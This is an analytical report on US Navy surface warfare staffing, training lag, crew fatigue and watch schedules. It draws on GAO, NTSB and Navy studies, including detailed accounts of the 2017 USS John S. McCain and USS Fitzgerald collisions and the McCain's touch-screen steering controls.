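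The Navy still has trouble retaining junior surface warfare officers. In *Surface Warfare Junior Officer Retention Playbook*, a Navy guide for commanders, Francis (2025) reports that about 900 officers enter each year to produce about 300 department heads. Each departure costs the Navy more than $900,000. Francis calls the year-to-year instability in retention "unsustainable".

Training has grown much more than retention. In *A new era of maritime excellence*, an article from the Navy's surface warfare schools, Goulette (2026) reports that officers can now expect more than 800 hours in bridge simulators, up from about 300 before the Navy set up two new training centers in 2020. New officers take a six-week ship-driving course after the basic one, and a three-week course later. Goulette writes that the Navy used to assume too often that officers trained on the job were competent, and that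 it now tests whether they are.

In 2019 the Navy expected the new courses and simulator buildings to cost about $467 million through 2025. Officials estimated that the discs had saved about $400 million over eight years. The two sums are not directly comparable, because the new program does more than undo the 2003 cut, but they are close enough to make the original saving look doubtful.

Simulators do not solve the crowding at sea. GAO had asked the Navy to study whether recruiting so many officers was limiting their practice. The Navy had collected more than 3,200 sets of data for the study by October 2024, but by December it had not reported an evaluation to GAO.

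### How a gap reaches the senior ranks

The training lag is the time from when a replacement starts training until that person can do the job. For a department head, it is about eight years. Senior officials told Pendleton that it could take 16 years or more to learn whether the new training had produced better commanding officers, presumably because officers take about that long to reach command.

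To illustrate the effect of such a lag, suppose 90 people join an organization each year. A third stay and become seniors after eight years, and each serves four years as a senior, so there are always 120 seniors. The organization cuts basic training for everyone who joins in years 1 to 4, then fully restores it in year 5.

| Year | 1–8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
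| Seniors who had full basic training | 120 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 |

For eight years the senior staff look unchanged. The low point comes in year 12, eight years after the last poorly trained group joined and well after the organization fixed its training. Managers who judged the cut by the quality of their senior staff would have seen no harm in year 8 and might have cut training again.

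People can make up for poor basic training over eight years of work, so the example exaggerates the damage in that respect. But it also understates the damage, because the seniors of years 9 to 15 teach the people who join in those years. These seniors may not be able to pass on what they missed themselves, even though the school has gone back to teaching it.

By the same arithmetic, Navy officers who began their training with discs between 2003 and 2010 became department heads between 2011 and 2018, and those who stayed would reach command from about 2019 to 2026. So in 2017, new department heads had started with discs, while officers reaching command had taken the six-month course. These dates assume a typical career and do not show how well any officer on the Fitzgerald or the McCain could do the job.

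Stopping recruitment would produce the same pattern, except that senior jobs would be empty instead of filled by people with weaker training. Extra money can do little about this in the short term. Brown told Congress in 2020 that gaps among middle-ranking and senior enlisted sailors were the hardest to fill because their experience takes time to build. A company can sometimes hire experienced people from a competitor, but only if the competitor kept training juniors. That is less certain if the whole industry hires fewer juniors because AI does their work.

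## Watch rotations, workload and fatigue

Fully trained watchstanders can still miss a danger because they are tired. GAO reports that bridge watchstanders had slept little or not at all the night before each of the 2017 collisions. Crew size affects fatigue partly because someone has to stand each watch, however few people are aboard.

### Sharing a watch

Some stations on a ship need someone there day and night. If N qualified people share a station equally, each stands watch for 24/N hours a day. That is six hours for four people, eight for three and twelve for two.

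Most watchstanders also have other work. Garbacz (2019), in *How Increased Manning Affects Crewmembers' Workload Inport and Underway*, analyzed logs in which crew members of two destroyers recorded their activities in 15-minute blocks. At sea, officers averaged 7.4 hours a day on watch, close to the 8 hours each would stand if three people shared the watch equally. They also averaged 6.3 hours on other work: about 3.5 on administration, 1.2 in meetings, 0.9 on training and 0.7 on maintenance.

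Every case in the table below includes 6.3 hours of other work and an assumed three hours a day for meals, washing and handing over the watch.

| People sharing the station | Hours on watch | Other work | Meals, washing, handovers | Left for sleep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The last column overstates how much people could sleep, because some of that time comes in pieces too short to sleep in. Two people could not keep going for long on 2.7 hours. They would lose sleep and also skip meetings, put off maintenance or stop training juniors.

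Each further loss adds more than the last to the remaining people's watch time. Going from eight people to seven adds 26 minutes a day for each person left, going from four to three adds two hours, and going from three to two adds four.

### One missing specialist

Fletcher (2018), in *The Unresourced Burden on United States Navy Sailors at Sea*, estimated how much longer sailors work when some of a destroyer's 280 funded enlisted positions are empty, assuming the others share the missing sailors' work equally. She estimated that each remaining sailor works 1.1 more hours a day when 10 percent of the crew is missing and 2.3 more when 19 percent is missing.

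By the same method, one missing sailor adds an average of about 15 minutes of work a week for each of the other 279, but most of them cannot do that sailor's job. If the missing sailor was one of three people qualified for a station, the other two each stand an extra 28 hours of watch a week, and the rest of the crew may notice no difference.

The Navy has two measures that partly show whether a ship has enough people to share its watches. "Fill" compares the number of people aboard with the number of funded positions, while "fit" counts only people with the right skills and pay grade. In October 2018, one of the destroyers that Garbacz studied had a fill of 98.9 percent and a fit of 85.3 percent. Neither measure shows how many people have qualified for a particular watch, and newcomers who are still learning a station cannot yet take a share of its watches.

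Crews also had little slack to cover a gap. Fletcher notes that training and other duties raised the 70-hour week that planners used to 81 hours at sea, or 12 hours a day from Monday to Saturday and nine on Sunday. In November 2017, a Navy fatigue policy advised captains to limit workdays to 12 hours. Even a full crew working to plan would reach that limit six days a week.

### Two watch officers on a merchant ship

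Unlike American warships, merchant ships have legal limits on working hours. According to Fletcher's summary, US law limits merchant deck and engine crews to eight hours a day and requires at least three watches, so at least three people must share each station.

International rules let a ship either limit work to 14 hours in any day and 72 in a week, or guarantee at least 10 hours of rest in a day and 77 in a week. The choice matters when only two officers share the bridge watch, because each stands watch for 84 hours a week. That breaks the 72-hour limit on work but complies with the rest rule, since 77 hours of rest leave 91 hours for work. Each officer then has seven hours a week for paperwork, cargo and other duties.

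Officers working six hours on and six off would also comply with the limits on rest hours, although they would never have more than six hours at a time to eat, wash and sleep. Fletcher also lists three watches as the minimum under the international training convention, and that requirement protects officers from this schedule.

When two people share a watch, rearranging their hours can help only a little. A rotation of seven hours on, five off, five on and seven off, included in Shattuck's (2026) list of studies, lengthens one break to seven hours, but each person still stands watch for 12 hours a day.

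Fletcher also cites a study of seafarers that linked both burnout and sleepiness to incidents at sea. Burnout may be harder to fix than tiredness because a few nights' rest does not easily cure it.

### How much officers sleep

In 2020 GAO surveyed a random sample of surface warfare officers and received 351 usable responses, a 41 percent response rate. It analyzed the answers of the 143 who had been to sea in the previous year and had stood watch in charge of navigation, combat systems or propulsion. The margins of error are up to 10 percentage points.

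GAO estimated that 14 percent of these officers got the recommended seven or more hours of sleep on their most recent deployment, while 67 percent got five hours or less. About 88 percent served on ships that did not limit workdays to 12 hours, and 84 percent said that crew fatigue sometimes or often affected the ship's operations.

About 94 percent of the officers said they had never missed a watch, but 65 percent said they sometimes or often had reduced alertness and trouble focusing. The watch schedule would have shown every station staffed and no sign of this fatigue.

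Officers who felt strongly about sleep may have been more likely to reply. However, the Navy ran its own survey of officers and enlisted sailors that year, with more than 10,000 responses, and got a similar result, an average of 5.4 hours of sleep a day. The Navy's respondents were not a representative sample either, but it would be surprising if both surveys were badly wrong in the same direction.

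### What lost sleep does to a watchstander

Researchers often measure alertness with the psychomotor vigilance test, in which a person watches for a signal and responds as fast as possible each time it appears. The test resembles the dull part of a watch, when almost nothing happens but a late response could have serious consequences.

Fletcher describes a laboratory experiment that restricted people's sleep for seven days. Those limited to three to five hours a night reacted much more slowly, and three days of recovery did not fully restore their original speed. On this evidence, an officer who sleeps five hours a night for a week cannot make up for it with one good night before a difficult passage.

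Shattuck's team at the Naval Postgraduate School, which has studied sailors' sleep since 2002, has also used the test at sea. The team found that sailors' scores on a daytime sleepiness questionnaire predicted how well they did on the test.

Long stretches awake have a similar effect. According to Navy policy, performance falls to 75 percent of normal or less after 18 hours awake. The scheduling software the Navy uses to model fatigue predicts that people eventually become as impaired as someone with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent, the usual legal limit for driving in the United States.

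A tired crew member watching an automated system will probably lose concentration before Bainbridge's half-hour limit, and will have more trouble working out what has gone wrong when an alarm sounds.

### Why better rotations were not enough

The timing of sleep matters as well as the amount. Shattuck, Matsangas and Powley studied 77 sailors in the reactor department of the aircraft carrier USS Nimitz, who worked five hours on and ten off. They slept about seven hours a day on average, but because the schedule repeated every 15 hours, their watches and sleep came at different times each day. They had stretches of 20 to 22 hours awake, and their mood worsened.

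In its 2017 policy, the Navy therefore told ships to use rotations aligned with the body clock, in which sailors stand watch and sleep at the same times every day. Most ships did so. In both 2020 surveys, about 85 percent of respondents had such a rotation. The most common one in GAO's survey was three hours on and nine off, with four people sharing each station.

The table above leaves four people sharing a station 8.7 hours for sleep, yet two-thirds of the officers slept five hours or less. The Navy's survey, in which respondents spent 69 percent of their waking time working, gives an idea of where the time went. For someone who sleeps 5.4 hours and is awake for 18.6, that works out to about 3.7 hours a day on watch, 4.1 on their department's work and 5.0 in meetings and individual training.

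A fixed rotation protects time for sleep only if nobody schedules other work during it. A sailor who stands watch from midnight to three and from noon to three can sleep between three in the morning and noon. A drill at nine takes away a third of that time. The Navy's review of the 2017 accidents warned that new rotations would not be enough unless ships also managed their workload and daily routines.

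### Testing whether more sailors means more sleep

Green (2009) named smaller crews and longer working hours as primary causes of fatigue at sea. This can be tested directly by adding sailors to a ship and seeing whether the crew sleeps more. The Navy has tried this twice, but both times it had trouble finding the additional sailors.

In its review of the 2017 accidents, the Navy ordered a comparison of two similar destroyers. One was to get 27 extra sailors before both ships began a period of training and inspections in October 2018. The sailors did not arrive in time, and for a while that ship had the smaller crew. Thirty arrived between February and April 2019, most on temporary orders, so the researchers could compare the crews only in the last round of measurements.

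*How Increased Manning Affects Crewmembers' Fatigue, Mood, and Sleep Patterns* (Murph, 2019) found that, in that round, sailors on the ship with the extra people slept 43 minutes more a day than those on the other ship (6.35 hours compared with 5.64) and were in a better mood. Garbacz found that they also worked 48 minutes less a day, but he compared 8 sailors with 12, and a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

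If crew size accounts for the whole difference in sleep between the two ships, the extra sailors closed about half of the gap between 5.64 hours and the recommended seven. This is the best available estimate of how much crew size contributes to fatigue, but it is weak because both ships were in port, the measurements were about three months apart, and the ships had different captains and schedules.

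The second attempt took place in the engineering department of the destroyer USS Gonzalez. Shattuck told Seapower, in *Fatigue at Sea*, that ships were "always undermanned" and that her team wanted to see what would happen if one had the crew the Navy says it needs. Veloria (2021) reported in *Analysis of Sleep, Mood, and Workload of Engineering Sailors Onboard USS Gonzalez* that the department did not get enough extra sailors for the test.

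Veloria compared two 15-day periods at sea. In the second, the department had a lighter schedule and more sailors worked rotations aligned with the body clock. Their mood improved, and the share who called their sleep inadequate fell from 74 to 52 percent. But the 16 sailors whose sleep he could compare averaged 6.3 hours in both periods. So changing the schedule seems to have made sailors feel better without giving them more sleep, although the pandemic may also have affected them.

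### Meetings, inspections and habit

GAO asked officers what prevented their ships from managing fatigue. These are the shares of officers who said each barrier applied to a moderate or great extent.

| Barrier | Share of officers |
| --- | --- |
| Extra administrative and other side duties | 73% |
| Work requirements | 67% |
| Too few sailors | 61% |
| Too few qualified sailors | 58% |
| Lack of support from leaders | 26% |

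The order of the first four is uncertain, given the margins of error. The four also overlap, because side duties take up more of each person's day when fewer people share them.

Optimal manning had largely spared officers, and ships had more trainee officers than they needed, so cuts to officer numbers cannot be the main reason the officers in GAO's survey were tired. They may have been covering for missing enlisted sailors, or too few officers may have been qualified to take charge of a watch. Their answers are also consistent with ships simply giving people too much to do.

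Some of that work comes from rules written with little thought for small teams. Fletcher describes a requirement that each supervisor inspect one completed maintenance job a week. A division with three supervisors and only 12 maintenance jobs a quarter would have to inspect those 12 jobs a total of 39 times. The inspections are meant to catch poor work, but they take time from people who also stand watch. Fletcher found that Navy offices issued new requirements without asking the manpower office how they would affect sailors' workload at sea.

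Panagiotis Matsangas, a former Greek naval officer on Shattuck's team, told the Naval Postgraduate School that "changing the mentality of people and the way they think" was harder than designing a new schedule. Many officers had learned to go without sleep and took pride in it.

Captains can do something about fatigue without extra sailors. In *Wearable Data Utility and Perceived Value*, Markwald, Roma and colleagues describe a trial in which 1,362 sailors on nine destroyers received sleep-tracking rings for deployments in 2024 and 2025. Captains got a summary every two weeks. One cleared the ship's internal schedule for two days before and after passages through dangerous waters so that the crew could rest. Others introduced quiet hours or moved drills and meetings. One wanted to see individual results to know if his best helmsman was short of sleep before a difficult maneuver. The summaries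 had gaps because about a third of the sailors provided data for fewer than a quarter of nights.

A captain can cut only so much. Individual training takes up a good part of the day, but without it a ship would later have fewer qualified people to share the watches.

### Progress since 2021

Sailors do not seem to be sleeping much more than in GAO's 2020 survey, in which 86 percent of officers got less than seven hours a night. *When Sleep Becomes Strategy* reports a 2024 study of more than 5,200 Navy personnel in which about 85 percent of sailors got less than seven hours. The two studies covered different groups, so a small improvement is still possible.

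In December 2020 the Navy raised its minimum for sleep from 7 to 7.5 hours and dropped its advice to limit shifts to eight hours. Since 2022 it has required ships to collect data on fatigue. GAO reports that programs to track sleep and plan watches had shown promise but lacked dedicated funding to expand. By January 2026 the Navy had put one office in charge of fatigue and expected to have a plan by September 2027 for funding and introducing a fatigue-management system.

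In a 2022 Navy survey, the two leading causes of poor sleep were workload and uncomfortable mattresses. The Navy expects to finish developing better mattresses by September 2028. GAO has recommended that the Navy deal with the causes of fatigue, and it is keeping that recommendation open until the Navy replaces the mattresses on all ships and addresses its shortage of sailors.

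## The USS John S. McCain collision

Just before 05:24 on August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned left across the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The tanker's bow opened a 28-foot-wide hole in the destroyer's side. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The 14 people on the destroyer's bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24, according to Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision*. The article summarizes the investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. For about three minutes the bridge team believed that the steering had failed, but it was working the whole time and control of it had moved to the next seat.

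### The bridge control system

In 2016 the Navy replaced the McCain's traditional steering controls with the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, made by Northrop Grumman. Sailors now steered with a wheel and set the speed on a touch screen. The Singapore Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's report, *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), lists five stations from which sailors could steer. Two of them, the helm and the lee helm, were side by side at one console on the bridge. Another, aft steering, was a backup at the rear of the ship. The helmsman normally controlled both steering and speed, but in difficult waters a lee helmsman took over the speed.

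In the normal, computer-assisted mode, sailors at both stations had to press a button to transfer steering control from one to the other. Backup manual mode bypassed the steering computer and let any station take control without the other's agreement. It was designed this way so that if an attack destroyed the bridge, sailors elsewhere could take over without waiting for a reply.

The ship had two propeller shafts, each with its own throttle. Sailors could link the throttles, which the Navy calls "ganging", so that moving one moved both. Transferring the throttles to another station unlinked them, and whoever took over had to link them again on the screen. If he didn't, he might slow one shaft and leave the other at full speed, and the ship would turn toward the slower side.

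The helm and aft steering also had a large red override button. Pressing it brought steering to the station where the button was.

### Fewer people on the bridge

The Navy bought the system partly to reduce the number of people needed on the bridge. A contract notice printed in Marine Link's *Sperry Wins Integrated Bridge Deal* (2008) states that its focus was "to automate many manual functions to reduce manning levels and watch stander requirements". Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for the news organization ProPublica in 2019, report that a destroyer's bridge could hold a dozen or more people and that the new system would let as few as three navigate the ship. Some of the dozen were there to learn, so the system would have replaced fewer than nine people per watch. The Navy told Congress that the main benefit was operating with fewer watchstanders, and that navigation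 would also be safer.

The system on the McCain had problems almost from the start. It crashed while combining radar images with charts, and it kept reporting steering faults, most of them false alarms. The Navy normally required a specially trained technician on board to maintain it, but senior commanders had waived this requirement because of staffing shortfalls. The ship's second-in-command told investigators that the crew usually dealt with a fault by rebooting. In August 2017 the system issued alerts 63 times, and the ship was on its way to Singapore to have programmers examine the system.

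The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, had stopped trusting the system because of the false alarms and often ran it in backup manual mode, which he thought gave him more direct control. Soule, in *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a blog post that draws on the full NTSB report, notes that captains of other ships told Sanchez they also preferred this mode, although the Navy's written guidance gave computer-assisted steering as normal. Sanchez trusted the automation too little, whereas research has mostly warned about people who trust it too much. By avoiding computer-assisted steering, he gave up the requirement that two people agree before steering control was transferred.

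### The last five minutes

The times here come from the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, except where another source is named.

Sanchez came to the bridge at 01:15. At 04:36 he ordered the steering into backup manual mode. The ship was due to enter the strait's traffic lanes at about 05:20, in the dark, at 20 knots, overtaking merchant ships. For such passages the Navy has a larger and more specialized team, the sea and anchor detail. Sanchez had scheduled it for 06:00, although his navigator, operations officer and second-in-command had all recommended calling it earlier. Miller and colleagues report that he wanted to give his crew another hour of rest. He had heard that sailors on the Fitzgerald had been working 100-hour weeks before its collision two months earlier.

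At 05:19, Sanchez saw the helmsman struggling to steer and adjust the speed at the same time, and ordered the team to split the two tasks. The helmsman had joined the Navy in February, had steered the ship alone only six times, and had just taken the wheel so that the previous helmsman could get breakfast. The previous helmsman stayed and took the lee helm. Nobody had discussed a split at the planning meeting, and the new helmsman could remember doing it only once or twice.

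At 05:20:39, steering moved to the lee helm along with throttle control, though the team had meant to transfer only the throttles. Investigators never established who had moved it. All three sailors at the console denied touching the steering controls, and the system's logs showed no fault. The screens showed which station had control, but in green text only slightly larger than a word processor's usual 12-point type. The helmsman had been holding the rudder one to four degrees to the right to counter a current. When steering moved, the rudder returned to center and the ship began to drift left.

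At 05:21, with the tanker 582 yards away, the helmsman found that the wheel did nothing and reported a loss of steering. The conning officer, who gives the steering orders, told him to switch to the standby steering units, and someone announced the emergency over the loudspeakers to send sailors to aft steering.

The first step in the emergency procedure was to press the red button at the helm, which the helmsman thought would send control to aft steering. According to Soule, the officer of the deck skipped the step because she believed the system was already in backup manual mode. The system had been in that mode, but it switched to computer-assisted mode when steering moved to the lee helm. The NTSB found that pressing the button at this point would have restored steering and probably prevented the collision (the boating magazine PassageMaker reprinted the findings in full).

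The sailor supervising the console had transferred the port throttle before the helmsman's report interrupted him. At 05:22 he transferred the starboard throttle. The lee helmsman remembered linking the two again, but according to the logs they stayed separate. A second after the starboard transfer, Sanchez ordered the ship slowed to 10 knots, and the lee helmsman slowed only the port shaft.

| Time | Station with steering | Port shaft order (rpm) | Starboard shaft order (rpm) | Heading | Turn to the left (degrees per second) |
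| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 05:21:00 | Lee helm | 87 | 87 | 229° | 0.26 |
| 05:22:04 | Lee helm | 87 | 87 | 216° | 0.25 |
| 05:22:40 | Lee helm | 44 | 87 | 204° | 0.41 |
| 05:23:06 | Aft steering | 32 | 87 | 192° | 0.50 |
| 05:23:24 | Helm | matched | matched | 183° | 0.54 |
| 05:23:44 | Aft steering | matched | matched | 177° | 0.04 |

About three-quarters of the turn came after the shafts were mismatched, though the ship would have kept turning slowly even without the mismatch. The officers were looking for the cause in the steering, which had set off many alarms. Sanchez later recalled staring at an indicator that showed the rudder centered while the ship swung left.

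At 05:23, the lookout reported that the ship was closing on the tanker. The report went to the combat information center, a separate room where sailors track other vessels, and the center passed it back to the bridge. Aft steering took control at 05:23:01, the bridge took it back 15 seconds later, and aft steering regained it 11 seconds after that. During these changes the rudder briefly went 33 degrees to the left.

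Professional Mariner's article states that nobody pressed the red button on the bridge. Miller and colleagues write that a sailor pressed it at 05:23:16, mistakenly believing it would help aft steering. The Navy's log records the helm taking control at that second, which fits their account but does not prove it, because a station could also take control from the menu. If the sailor did press the button then, it did harm, because aft steering already had working control.

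By 05:23:44 right rudder had almost stopped the turn. The tanker struck 14 seconds later. The collision flooded a sleeping compartment below the waterline in under a minute, and only two of the 12 sailors inside got out.

### What the Safety Board found

The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. It also lists contributing factors: the bridge team lost situation awareness, the team did not follow the emergency procedure, and the ship was in backup manual mode.

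The table sorts the Board's 27 findings by subject. A few would fit in more than one row.

| Subject | Findings | What the NTSB concluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causes ruled out | 4 | Weather, the tanker's equipment and crew credentials, and the destroyer's machinery were not to blame |
| How the ship came to turn | 8 | A watchstander moved steering by mistake, nobody corrected the drift, and the throttles and aft steering made the turn worse |
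| Interface | 2 | Backup mode let one station take steering alone, and the touch-screen design made the errors more likely |
| Procedures | 3 | Written procedures did not explain how to transfer control, and the crew neither used the override nor warned other ships by radio |
| Training | 1 | Training did not ensure that watchstanders could do basic tasks such as transferring control |
| Fatigue | 1 | Watchstanders were acutely fatigued, especially the lee helmsman |
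| Supervision and awareness | 3 | The team changed critical controls near other ships, did not monitor the lee helmsman and lost track of the situation |
| Information for other ships | 2 | The destroyer was not broadcasting its position, and the tanker's master could not have recognized the danger in time |
| Navy oversight | 1 | The Navy did not effectively oversee procedures, training and fatigue |
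| Number of people on watch | 2 | The tanker had too few people on its bridge under its company's rules, but more would probably not have helped |

The number of findings in a row does not show how important it is. Training has only one, but it is part of the probable cause and the evidence for it is strong. Soule reports that the McCain's checklist for qualifying a helmsman did not require him to show that he could transfer control between stations. The chief petty officer who trained the helmsmen told a court that he had received at most an hour of instruction on the system. The Navy found that the most senior officer responsible for the training standards did not understand the transfer procedure either. Sailors could not look it up, because the written procedures left out the steps for transferring the throttles and did not warn that a transfer could unlink them.

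Two of the three sailors at the console, the lee helmsman and the supervisor, came from the cruiser USS Antietam, which had a different console. The Antietam had run aground early in 2017, and the Navy sent them to the McCain to fill shortages while their ship was under repair. Sanchez signed the supervisor's qualification card on the day he arrived. The chief petty officer said he had cleared the Antietam sailors without proper training because they were already qualified on their old ship and the McCain had a heavy workload.

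The lee helmsman said he had not slept the night before. The conning officer, who had been a Navy officer for two months, had slept three hours. Lack of sleep may explain why people were slow to work out what was happening, but rest would not have corrected a misunderstanding of the red button.

The Singapore investigators also noticed that although the helmsman reported the problem promptly, nobody on the bridge checked whether the steering had really failed. They suggested that when the gap in rank is too wide, juniors concentrate on their own tasks and are less likely to intervene.

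### Crew error or bad equipment

The Navy and ProPublica largely agree on what happened, but they disagree on how much to blame the equipment.

When the U.S. Navy released its report in November 2017, the Navy's head, Admiral John Richardson, emphasized "multiple failures by watch standers". The Navy charged Sanchez with homicide but dropped the charge before trial. He and the chief petty officer both pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. In 2019 a Navy spokesman told Miller and colleagues that there was "no single cause" but listed complacency, overconfidence and disregard for the rules.

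Some evidence supports this view. Sanchez rejected the advice of three officers and then rearranged the ship's controls in heavy traffic. The officer of the deck and the conning officer had both missed the planning meeting. Other destroyers had used the system since 2011 without a major accident.

Miller and colleagues argue that the Navy punished sailors for failing to master a flawed system that the Navy itself did not fully understand. The Navy's own review of its 2017 accidents found that the system had "known vulnerabilities" in transferring control. The Maritime Executive's *US Navy Releases Fleetwide Readiness Review* reports that the review also found serious problems with the McCain's throttle and helm interface. After the collision, the Navy told the captain of every destroyer with the system to split steering and speed control between two sailors, as Sanchez had been trying to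 do.

The misunderstandings were too widespread to blame mainly on careless individuals. Captains of several ships preferred the riskier mode, and many sailors on the McCain misunderstood the red button in the same way. But a sailor who knew what the button did could have recovered the steering almost at once, so ProPublica goes too far when it questions whether any amount of training could have been adequate. The NTSB blamed both training and design, which fits the evidence better than blaming mainly the individuals or mainly the design.

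### The return to physical throttles

In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles back on destroyers with the touch-screen system. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reports that the throttles were the most common request when the Navy surveyed its crews. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw ship programs, called the helm controls "overly complex". Shipbuilders had been largely free to design bridges as they liked because the Navy had no specification for bridge design.

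According to Task & Purpose, physical throttles make it easier to tell whether the two propellers are turning at the same speed. They help others on the bridge as well as the person operating them, because an officer standing behind the lee helmsman could see two levers in different positions without reading a screen. This makes a crew better able to check the ship's controls without adding people.

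The Navy has been slow to install physical throttles. It planned the first installation for summer 2020, and that May it bought throttle kits as part of a $27.4 million contract, according to Army Recognition's *Northrop Grumman to procure integrated bridge and navigation systems* (2020). Miller and colleagues reported a plan to refit 32 existing destroyers over seven years. The Fitzgerald's crew trained on the new version in May 2023, but Sullivan's *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (2023) reports that their ship would not receive it until 2024.

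Meanwhile, the Navy has begun putting another control system on destroyers, starting with USS Delbert D. Black. Ell (2025), in a Navy article about training the first destroyer crew to use it, describes the system as government-built steering software first developed for aircraft carriers. The Navy intends it to become the common system, but in May 2025 Navy engineers were still supporting two others. Until the older ones are gone, a sailor who moves between destroyers may again face unfamiliar controls. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* warns that training on one version may not enable a sailor to operate another safely.

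### Whether the McCain had too few people

The bridge had 14 people, enough for a system meant to let three navigate. Soule reports that displays of propeller speed were visible from almost anywhere on a similar ship's bridge, yet for more than a minute nobody on the McCain noticed that the propellers' speeds didn't match. A fifteenth person with the same training would probably have missed it too. The McCain also had a lookout, one of the jobs the Navy had cut under optimal manning, but the lookout reported the danger only in the last minute before the collision.

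Neither the NTSB's probable cause nor any of the seven recommendations in its *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) mentions crew size. One recommendation, that the Navy adopt the international rest standards for seafarers, might still require more sailors, because a ship with an overworked crew can meet those standards only with more people or less work.

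A shortage of people elsewhere could still have contributed, in three ways.

With all its positions filled, the McCain would not have needed the borrowed sailors. But its own helmsman understood the console no better than they did, and the chief who would have trained any replacements barely knew it himself, so a full crew would probably have been badly trained as well.

The missing technician is a weaker explanation. Someone who could stop the false alarms might have restored Sanchez's trust in the normal mode and so kept the safeguard in place. But Navy technicians who visited in January 2017 could not reproduce the system's crashes and told him that the potential for such failures was "inherent", so one more technician on board might not have done better.

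The strongest link between reduced staffing and the collision is Sanchez's decision to let people rest. The U.S. Navy concluded that a collision would have been unlikely if he had called the sea and anchor detail early enough, because the detail would have put a master helmsman and a qualified lee helmsman at the console. Both were already on board, and Sanchez would have had less reason to leave them off watch if his crew had been less tired. But his officers had advised him to call the detail, and he could have done so and cut other work later in the day.

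Accounts of the McCain collision describe unfilled jobs and heavy workloads but do not attribute them to the crew cuts that began in 2001 under optimal manning. By 2017, the Navy had been restoring crews for several years. The accident is good evidence that a crowded bridge can lack the capacity to check its automation, but only modest evidence that a larger crew would have prevented the collision.

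The Navy's 2017 review, as quoted by Miller and colleagues, criticized designers for adding automation to cut crews and costs "without considering the effect to operators" who knew the older controls. Even before anyone leaves, a plan to reduce staff can therefore make failures harder to catch if it introduces controls that the existing staff do not understand. The Navy has since given up some of the staff savings it hoped for by issuing instructions to split steering and speed control, which put two sailors at a console that one could operate. Since late 2018, captains have also had to certify that their crews know how to transfer control.

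## The USS Fitzgerald, Helge Ingstad and Manawanui accidents

The McCain's bridge was crowded, but its crew was tired and did not understand the controls. In two other naval accidents, on the destroyer USS Fitzgerald and the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad, the officer in charge misjudged another ship that people on the bridge had already seen. In a third, the crew of New Zealand's survey ship Manawanui misunderstood their controls, much as the McCain's crew had.

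### USS Fitzgerald

At 01:30 on June 17, 2017, the Fitzgerald was heading south off Japan at 22 knots, across the route merchant ships take to Tokyo Bay. The container ship ACX Crystal struck the Fitzgerald's starboard side and tore a 13-by-17-foot hole below the waterline. Seven sailors died in the sleeping compartment behind it.

Six people were on the Fitzgerald's bridge, and seven in the combat information center had duties tracking nearby ships. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* (2020) reports that the officer of the deck had been on the ship for a year and had stood three or four bridge watches in those waters. Her assistant had never stood a navigation watch there. The conning officer had become an officer in January and was on his first ship. All of them held the qualifications the Navy required, but the ship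 had spent most of 2016 in a shipyard, and the crew could not practice at sea during that time.

The captain's standing orders required the officer of the deck to call him about any ship that would pass within three miles. The captain went to bed at about 23:00, and his second-in-command left the bridge soon afterward. The second-in-command later told investigators that he did not trust the officer of the deck. He had counted on an experienced sailor in the combat information center to back her up, but that sailor described his involvement with the bridge as "somewhat limited".

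At 00:33 the officer of the deck called the captain about a group of ships. She did not call him again, although several more ships came within three miles. At about 01:08 she saw two ships on the radar, 12 miles away off the starboard bow. Under the international collision rules, the Fitzgerald had to keep clear of them. The radar later predicted that one of them, the Crystal, would pass three-quarters of a mile behind the destroyer, and this satisfied her. At about 01:20 her assistant looked at the Crystal through large binoculars and told her to slow down. She replied that slowing would make the situation worse. She also decided against turning behind both ships, because that would take the destroyer toward land, eight miles away.

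Two minutes later, someone ordered a ten-degree turn to starboard. The NTSB calculated that without the turn, the Fitzgerald would have crossed half a nautical mile ahead of the Crystal, and that the turn put it on a collision course. Investigators never learned the reason for the turn. The U.S. Navy had reported in 2017 that the ship held a steady course, and that the officer of the deck had mistaken the Crystal for another ship that would pass farther away. The Japan Transport Safety Board also concluded that the Fitzgerald's crew was focused on a different container ship. The officer of the deck recognized the danger about a minute before the collision.

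The crew of the combat information center should have caught the mistake. The standing orders required them to calculate, independently of the bridge, how close each ship would come. Rear Admiral Brian Fort, who led an internal Navy investigation, found that the two teams had "zero communication" before the collision, according to Navy Times (2019). The center's radar display was cluttered. Its crew could have switched to the bridge's radar, which was picking up the nearby ships, but they did not.

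Fort found masking tape over a radar control button that had been awaiting repair for 194 days. The crew had turned off the radar's automatic tracking because they believed it caused problems, so a petty officer pressed a button about 1,000 times an hour to track four or five ships by hand. The radar could have tracked 50 automatically. Keeping the display up to date left him little attention for what it showed.

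The NTSB, by contrast, lists one reported equipment fault in the two rooms, a radar console that it considered irrelevant. Both accounts can be right, because Fort could find no formal fault report for the taped-over button or for a bridge console that technicians had stripped for parts. Commanders who relied on fault reports would have thought the equipment was in better condition than it was.

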